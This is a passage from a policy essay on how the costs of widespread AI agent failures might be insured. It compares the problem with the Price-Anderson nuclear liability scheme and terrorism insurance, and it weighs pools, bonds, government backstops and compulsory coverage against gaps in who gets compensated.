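Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s, because one accident could cost more than any insurer could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which both limits what the industry must pay and requires it to have money ready. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the amounts for large commercial reactors as of 2025:

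| Source of money | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Payments from the whole industry, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| A possible 5% surcharge on the industry's payments | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides |

The industry would therefore pay at most about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full amount would take almost seven years, so some victims could wait a long time. The law does not specify a source for further money or guarantee that Congress will provide any, though people sometimes call this last tier government insurance.

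American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, much as some now exclude AI. But in the nuclear case, reactor owners replace the missing coverage by taking on all liability for harm to the public, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defenses.

The system paid quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. No accident has ever used up the private insurance for a site, so the industry's payments remain untested.

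Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public over $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, about half as much. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers, and might get less or wait longer if they relied on ordinary lawsuits.

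The nuclear industry's shared payments would be harder to copy for AI. After a nuclear accident, the owners of about 95 reactors would pay for damage that probably began at one site. In the 1,000-firm example, though, a third of the members would be victims. If the pool had $18 million, the other 667 firms would each have to pay about $480,000 to cover the rest, nearly half of what they would have lost if the fault had hit them too. Making AI developers pay instead would spread the cost among only a few large companies.

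### Proposals for AI

Leung and colleagues compare several ways to cover a failure that hits many firms at once:

| Arrangement | Who would pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Promises by AI developers to compensate customers | The developer | No developer will accept unlimited liability for every use of its model |
| An insurer owned by its members | Member firms | One fault may hit most members |
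| A pool run by insurers | Many insurers together | It is hard to decide which AI users belong |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster occurs | Nobody has agreed how to define an AI disaster |
| A government backstop | Taxpayers, above a set amount | It is politically difficult and may encourage carelessness |

The obstacle listed for member-owned insurers is inferred from the 1,000-firm example. Leung and colleagues expect the arrangements to appear in roughly this order because those near the top need less data and no new law.

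*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends that private insurers cover ordinary mistakes by agents and that a public or shared fund cover faults that affect many customers. Trout and colleagues outline a version with several tiers, in which the leading AI developers would insure one another and the government would cover the largest losses. In return, the government could demand better security or contributions to a fund. The rest of the industry might have to compensate the victims of a disaster if the company responsible could not.

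The main argument for acting early is that insurance can disappear just when people need it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers quickly stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. But a government backstop could leave taxpayers paying for risks that developers chose to take. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the government's terrorism insurance program has encouraged carelessness. Lawmakers would also have to guess how large a fund should be, because there have been so few AI claims.

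A government could also make insurance compulsory for firms that use AI agents in risky work. This would keep careful firms in the pool and make victims less likely to find that the firm responsible had no money. The Price-Anderson Act, as OpenJurist reproduces it, sets the required coverage for large reactors at the most that private insurers will sell. A similar rule for AI today would require about $50 million in coverage. But if insurers could exclude faults in the underlying model, firms would meet the requirement and still have no coverage for the worst case. Compulsory insurance would also let insurers decide who may use AI agents, and small firms might be unable to afford the audits.

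### Who is left without help

Money can replace a lost payment, but not a life or the privacy of a leaked medical record. It can also come too late, since a family that receives its missing Child Benefit after three months has still spent those months without it. In human safety nets, people often provide the same kind of help that was lost, as when an aunt raises her dead sister's child, and no insurer can provide that care.

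Insurance may also do little for people who never chose to rely on the agent. Some policies pay only for the customer's own losses. Liability insurance can pay outsiders, but usually only if they know they were harmed and can show that the firm is legally responsible. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone's job application, that person may never find out. Trout and colleagues note that insurers have no interest in harm spread thinly across society, because nobody can sue over it.

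Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google, alleging that false claims by its AI search feature lost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Google could pay if it lost, but many firms could not. If a firm with $50 million of insurance and no other money harmed 5,000 people by $50,000 each, they would receive at most a fifth of what they were owed. If the firm's policy excluded harm caused by AI, they might receive nothing.
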